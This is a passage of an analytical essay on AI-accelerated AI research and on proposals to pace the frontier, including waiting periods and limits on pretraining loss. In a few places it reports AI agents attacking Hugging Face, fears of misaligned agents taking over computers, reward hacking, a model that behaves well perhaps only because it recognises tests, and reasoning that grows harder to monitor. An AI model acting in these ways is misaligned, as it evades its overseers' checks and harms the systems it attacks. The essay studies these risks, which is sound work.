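where k is a constant. If AI adds only labour, then labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Two to three times the algorithmic progress therefore requires four to nine times the labour. The square comes from giving the two inputs equal weight, and other weights change the answer a great deal.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed for 2 times the algorithmic progress | Labour needed for 3 times the algorithmic progress |
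|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 times | 27 times |
| One half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks that after several months of accelerated progress, the necessary speed-up may have reached about 10 times, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares it to each researcher getting ten days of work done in one day, which is much more useful than a team ten times as large because large teams spend a lot of time on coordination.

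Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weak support, because METR had criticised this kind of staff estimate in May.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the acceleration it starts from. If compute accounted for half of the old progress, an acceleration of 1.9 times implies a 7.8-fold speed-up of labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The 1.4 figure for all developers implies only a 3.2-fold speed-up.

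Cotra's formula also assumes that AI adds only labour. If AI has made experiments cheaper or better chosen as well, Anthropic got the same progress with less extra labour than the formula implies.

### What would make the acceleration compound or fade

A doubled pace could be a temporary gain or the start of a runaway process. If each doubling of AI's research ability multiplies total research effort by u, and the next doubling takes d times as much effort as the last, then each doubling takes d/u times as long as the one before.

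If u is 1.5, d is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months. The formula fits infinitely many doublings into 30 months, so it must fail before then, but progress could become extremely fast first. If u and d are swapped, the doublings take 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months, and the acceleration fades. Public data do not show whether u or d is larger. Cotra warns in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year".

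Her argument about harder ideas can also support a more reassuring forecast. Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. If AI's help stopped growing once it reached a tenfold speed-up, progress would stay fast for a while and then slow down.

Computing power is another possible limit. If research labour grows tenfold but the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, each day of labour has a tenth as much computing power for testing ideas. Training a new model from scratch also takes time, however quickly it was designed. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers these limits and diminishing returns, and concludes that none of them is decisive. It recommends that developers track the pace of software progress as an early warning.

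*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI cannot get past that stage, people will still limit how fast the most important work can go.

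Revenue could separately sustain the acceleration. Todd points out that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Progress from this extra compute would not count towards Anthropic's threshold, because the policy excludes growth in compute, but the resulting models would be just as capable.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, while METR was still at work. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

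Amodei proposed that independent evaluators get employee-like access to each leading developer, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. He also answered the objection that nobody knew what to do with the extra time a slowdown would provide. He thought this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models show many of these problems, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

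Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, after Anthropic had told investors that it had met the threshold. The essay outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

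Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security first.

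The waiting period is a form of staged release inside the company that delays only one use of the model, for 14 days. Its closest precedent is the 24-hour review before Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

### How much time the measures buy

Fourteen days of waiting does not delay progress by 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would speed up research by a factor of v compared with the previous one, a wait of w days costs

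w × (1 − 1/v)

days of research at the new pace. For a model that makes research 20% faster, the 14-day wait costs 2.3 days. For one that doubles the speed, it costs 7 days. The 60 to 90 days proposed for law would cost 10 to 15 days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second. If a new frontier model arrived every 90 days, a 90-day wait would always keep this research one generation behind.

None of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The wait makes more sense as time to inspect the model. One danger described in Anthropic's policy is that a misaligned model could influence how the company trains its successors, and two weeks of testing before that becomes possible is better than none. How much the wait helps depends on whether Anthropic also keeps unfinished versions away from capabilities research, since the 14 days start only when training ends.

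The training delay is a larger sacrifice. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. At twice the old pace, six weeks bring as much progress as twelve used to. OpenAI released a rival to Mythos Preview within 23 days, so six weeks could also give competitors time to gain ground. But the delay applies to one training run, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Using those improvements in January would recover some of the lost progress.

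### Far too little, or the wrong people deciding

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that Anthropic should stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where people could no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then postpone disaster by 84 days if, as he assumes for the sake of argument, no progress happens during the waits. If research continued with older models during the waits, the total delay would be 14 days if each new model made research 20% faster, or 42 days if each doubled its speed.

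Häggström compares the situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing down to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors must do the same. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do.

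Amodei replies in the November essay that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not. He also argues that a leading company can influence others to adopt better practices because they compete for the same staff and customers, and that a company has less of this influence when it is behind.

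The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely disaster is if Anthropic continues and how much a stop would change what other developers do. Häggström's principle is persuasive if stopping would delay the disaster. If competitors would reach the same point almost as soon, stopping would achieve much less, though it might still serve as a warning. Amodei's case depends on Anthropic using its lead to raise standards, and he concedes in his essay that being ahead also accelerates the field.

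Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in that answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but it slowed slightly on its own a month later.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, objects to who is making the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned but argues that Amodei's commercial ambitions come first, since Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares. Karpf thinks that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

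Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because governments require them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators. He predicts that an evaluator who does similar work to Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

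METR's autumn study provides some evidence both for and against its independence from Anthropic. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before that period and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic decided what to redact and dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, apart from free use of their models. METR also published a figure of 1.97 where Anthropic had told the public "not yet".

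The November essay answers part of Karpf's criticism, because a law would give an outside agency power over the waiting period. The law's drafters would still have to define what developers may not do during the wait. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum, from writing data-filtering code, which companies have let models do for years, to building a successor unaided. Lorica also asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. If the definition covers only a model building its successor unaided, a developer could keep using its newest model for most of the work that METR found was already speeding up progress.

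## Pretraining loss as a shared limit on new models

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers already calculate this loss, so the limit would avoid the need to define self-improvement.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text. He wants developers to use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their understanding and monitoring of AI had reached a set milestone.

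To start the process, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, expressed as log-perplexity. He acknowledges that this helps competitors judge OpenAI's position. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The last column gives scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

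| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was equivalent to a choice among 2.1.

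Pachocki connects some of these levels to abilities. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But the link to mathematics became clear only later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

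*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. Loss is hard to compare between companies, has no direct link to tests that a developer can act on, does not capture progress outside pretraining, and has an unknown floor. The floor matters because only the loss above it can be reduced. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30.

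On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI might need limits because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

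A limit set relative to people requires comparing models with people. A loss of 0.76 does not provide that comparison, so loss could at most serve as a proxy for such a limit.

### A fall seven times as fast

METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR puts the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times.

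The difference matters to anyone choosing a limit. At the new pace, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's 0.732 to Pachocki's 0.70 in two and a half months, compared with about a year and a half at the old pace. It would reach 0.68 in four months, compared with almost two and a half years.

The steeper line is based on at most six models released over nine months. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, but at least seven of them, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, came out before the break. Some of the later models may share the same pretraining, in which case they don't count as separate evidence. The data are good enough to show that loss fell much faster in 2026, but too sparse to show whether it fell steadily or in one or two jumps, and a forecast for 2027 depends on that.

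### What could have caused the break

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up with its own research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes this argument and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman then described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing power it could not exploit before. This could have happened without AI speeding up the research.

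A rough calculation supports gw. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to Astra's 0.761 takes about 31 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the normal rate in Anthropic's example, that takes 19 months. OpenAI took 30 months, from May 2024 to November 2026. The total improvement is therefore unremarkable, and the flat years before 2026 need explaining as much as the steep months that followed. The calculation uses an exponent measured on small models and different text. It also ignores the loss floor, and including it would raise the compute needed.

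AI may still have contributed, since agents could have helped to clear the backlog. METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of that company's recent acceleration to AI, and OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too.

Part of the break could also come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that with GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That would hide more than two years of progress at the old pace. The line before the break would then be too flat and the ratio of seven too high, but the fall in 2026 would still be real.

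The choice of test text is another possible problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train more on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that results for open-weight models were similar on code, web text and other material. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models could differ. The test text may also include code written by OpenAI's own models, which would be easier for similar models to predict.

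More data would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| A backlog of improvements | The date of each discovery, and whether the fall slows in 2027 |
| Larger training runs | Compute and amount of training data for each model |
| AI-assisted research | The improvements that agents found or tested, and how much human time they saved |
| A change in tokenizer | Loss per character of text instead of per token |
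| More training on code | Loss of the same 13 models on other kinds of text |
| Shorter delays before release | The date on which each model finished pretraining |

The last row matters because METR's chart uses release dates, so a company that starts releasing its models sooner after training will seem to improve faster for a while.

Index scores did not speed up by nearly the same factor. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason that METR researchers published on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use a series of output tokens. A loss test scores one prediction at a time, whereas on a benchmark the model can reason at length before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at single predictions without its final answers improving as much. METR presents this as a hypothesis,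 in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

### Anthropic's own curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his company's loss curve. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
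| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
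| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, but this does not mean its models predict better. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, each company tests on its own code, so readers can compare only the slopes. Slopes also depend on the text used, so it is fairer to compare the ratio of each company's later slope to its earlier one, which cancels out any difference in units.

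The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It fell roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from April 2026 to the unreleased November model. Released models alone show a smaller acceleration, because the best of them, Fable 5.2, had reached only 0.237. These estimates rely on few data points, and the acceleration would also be smaller if Mythos Preview were dated to February, when Anthropic's staff began using it.

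Anthropic's figures are therefore evidence against treating OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration as the new pace of the whole industry. A doubling matches METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall progress, and the rest of OpenAI's acceleration could easily come from the backlog that gw describes.

The unreleased models also show how far a company's internal models can be ahead of its products. In August, Anthropic already had a model with a loss of 0.238, almost as low as Fable 5.2's, which came out later. Anthropic uses the best of its unreleased models internally, and a limit on releases would not cover that use.

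### Almost equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that loss also summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as quickly as benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may itself be risky.

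Kaplan, though, sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on pretraining loss. It does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can easily distort it, and a limit on it could push them towards more dangerous methods.

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but their AECI scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI made this 22-point gain in 11 months, while at Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year it would have taken more than a year and a half.

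If developers had agreed in May 2024 not to train any model with a loss below 0.90, they could have trained o3 but not GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points.

The example slightly understates the importance of loss, because GPT-4.5 had not gone through the reasoning training that produced o3. Loss measures the starting point for later training, and a better starting point usually leads to a better finished model. A limit on loss would still slow progress, but it is unclear by how much.

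Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula that used only the base model's loss and the finished model's release date explained 90% of the variation in their scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the result applies to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and a year's worth of gains would take about 23 months.

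The true slowdown would probably be smaller. Developers in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining, but under a limit they would move researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning. The open-weight developers may also have learned from the answers of stronger closed models. If so, their gains at a fixed loss would be a poor guide to what the leading developers could achieve. Ivanov is unsure how well the result transfers, and notes that half speed might even be the right amount of slowing.

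### How a developer could distort the measure

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give an extreme example of gaming a limit on pretraining loss. A model could be extremely capable but assign zero probability to the letter Z, so that it never outputs one. Its loss on any text containing a Z would then be infinite.

A subtler version would also work. Because loss is an average of −ln p, a few terrible predictions can outweigh thousands of good ones. If one token in a thousand contains a particular symbol, and a model gives each such token a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its average loss rises by 0.1, which is most of the difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditors could catch this trick by checking the loss on individual tokens, or by briefly training the model further to bring back the hidden ability.

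Other changes are harder to police because they have legitimate uses. A developer might change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) declines at the end of a run. It might also train the model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Each change can raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse, and auditors might be unable to tell whether a company made it to evade the limit.

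Kaplan adds that customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by making its loss look worse. The company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results to lower its score on a broad index. That is an advantage of index scores, though a company could also understate them by testing a model with poor prompts or too little time to reason.

### Would more reinforcement learning be safer?

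Kaplan's third objection is that a developer facing a limit on pretraining would build smaller base models and train them more intensively with reinforcement learning. The developer might even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not apply.

Anthropic compared four models that went through the same later training. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which Kaplan attributes to more capable base models generalising better from alignment training. Anthropic also runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to pursue high rewards instead of doing what its developers intended.

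The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2, which behaved best, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because of the test.

Stronger pretraining can make models harder to monitor, which is a safety problem. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts this risk and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. He replies that better pretraining also improves the models that act as monitors. Better monitors help with checking what a model does, but they still can't read reasoning that it never writes down.

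The choice is between two risks that nobody has measured well. Kaplan's argument is a good reason not to limit only pretraining, but pretraining may still need a limit.

### Unused progress behind a limit

A limit on loss stops developers from training certain models, but not from discovering how to train them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused discoveries would build up into an overhang. Somebody could leak or steal them, and a company could use them all at once if the limit ended or the company broke it.

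Suppose a limit lasts 12 months and researchers keep finding improvements at a fraction q of their usual pace. When the limit ends, the next model can include 12q months of progress at once, and the lasting delay is 12(1 − q) months. If q is 1, models are weaker for a year, then gain a year's progress in a single step, with no lasting delay. If q is one half, both the jump and the delay are six months.

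This is why Larsen and colleagues also want to limit research on better pretraining methods. They point out that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang. A company that moves its computing power from capabilities research to safety can move it back, and a company that delays a release already has the stronger model. A limit on loss would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because developers could still use what they learn about training after pretraining.

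Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal anyway, even a simple version in which developers train no model to a lower loss for at least the next few months. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Developers could also lift the limit gradually, or keep it. The rules could improve as auditors learn how companies evade them, and a partial standard would give the industry something to add to. Larsen and colleagues consider other pacing proposals better, but think it matters less that this limit isn't tied to particular dangers, because safety and security are already inadequate.

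That argument depends heavily on what people do with the extra months. If researchers use them to learn how to monitor models, even a limit that causes no lasting delay could be worthwhile, because they would be better prepared for the jump. If they mostly prepare the next training run, the limit does little except make progress more abrupt. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that later training could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems without exceeding the limit. In that case, the limit would have come too late to prevent the outcome they fear most.

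### Where to set a threshold

Developers and lawmakers could set limits on several measures. The table compares the main ones.

| Measure | Available before release? | Comparable between companies? | Tied to a known danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Yes, if everyone counts the same stages | Only loosely, and less each year |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, before reinforcement learning | Only with the same test text and units | Only in hindsight so far |
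| Index score | Yes, once the model is finished | Yes, with the same benchmarks and settings | Only loosely |
| Task length | Yes, but careful tests take weeks | Yes, with the same tasks | Partly, through comparison with human work |

Compute is the easiest measure to check, but it has become a poor guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, including models that advanced the frontier. That makes Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview less likely. It also means most of these models, taken individually, fall below the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A limit on loss would automatically account for better algorithms.

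Index scores reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so they measure a finished model better than pretraining loss does, but they are imprecise. Epoch AI's public index puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. All three uncertainty intervals include 160, so if the limit were 160, the index could not show with confidence whether any of these models had crossed it. Test conditions also differ between models. For its own index, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as publicly available.

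Task length is the easiest of these measures to explain to a legislator, and it comes closest to Altman and Brockman's idea of a limit relative to people. But ErnestScribbler found that its scale could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a limit of 40 hours might be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The ranking of models would stay much the same, so the measure is better for comparing companies than for finding the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

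Only a direct test, not any of these measures, can show whether a model has a particular harmful ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. But a direct test requires a model that is already capable enough to be worth testing, so loss is most useful as an earlier warning. If loss falls unexpectedly far during pretraining, the developer can stop before reinforcement learning, improve its security and prepare the tests that the finished model will need.

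Kaplan proposes that developers keep loss as an early warning and add index scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for capabilities research. Using several measures leaves fewer gaps than using loss alone, but the limit then needs a rule for when they disagree, as they would have for GPT-4.5 and o3.

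Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would apply the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could test both companies' base models on the same secret text and report the loss per character. This would solve the problem that the published curves can't be compared directly because they use different texts and tokenizers. The text would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss, and it would have to be replaced regularly as new models learned from newer material.
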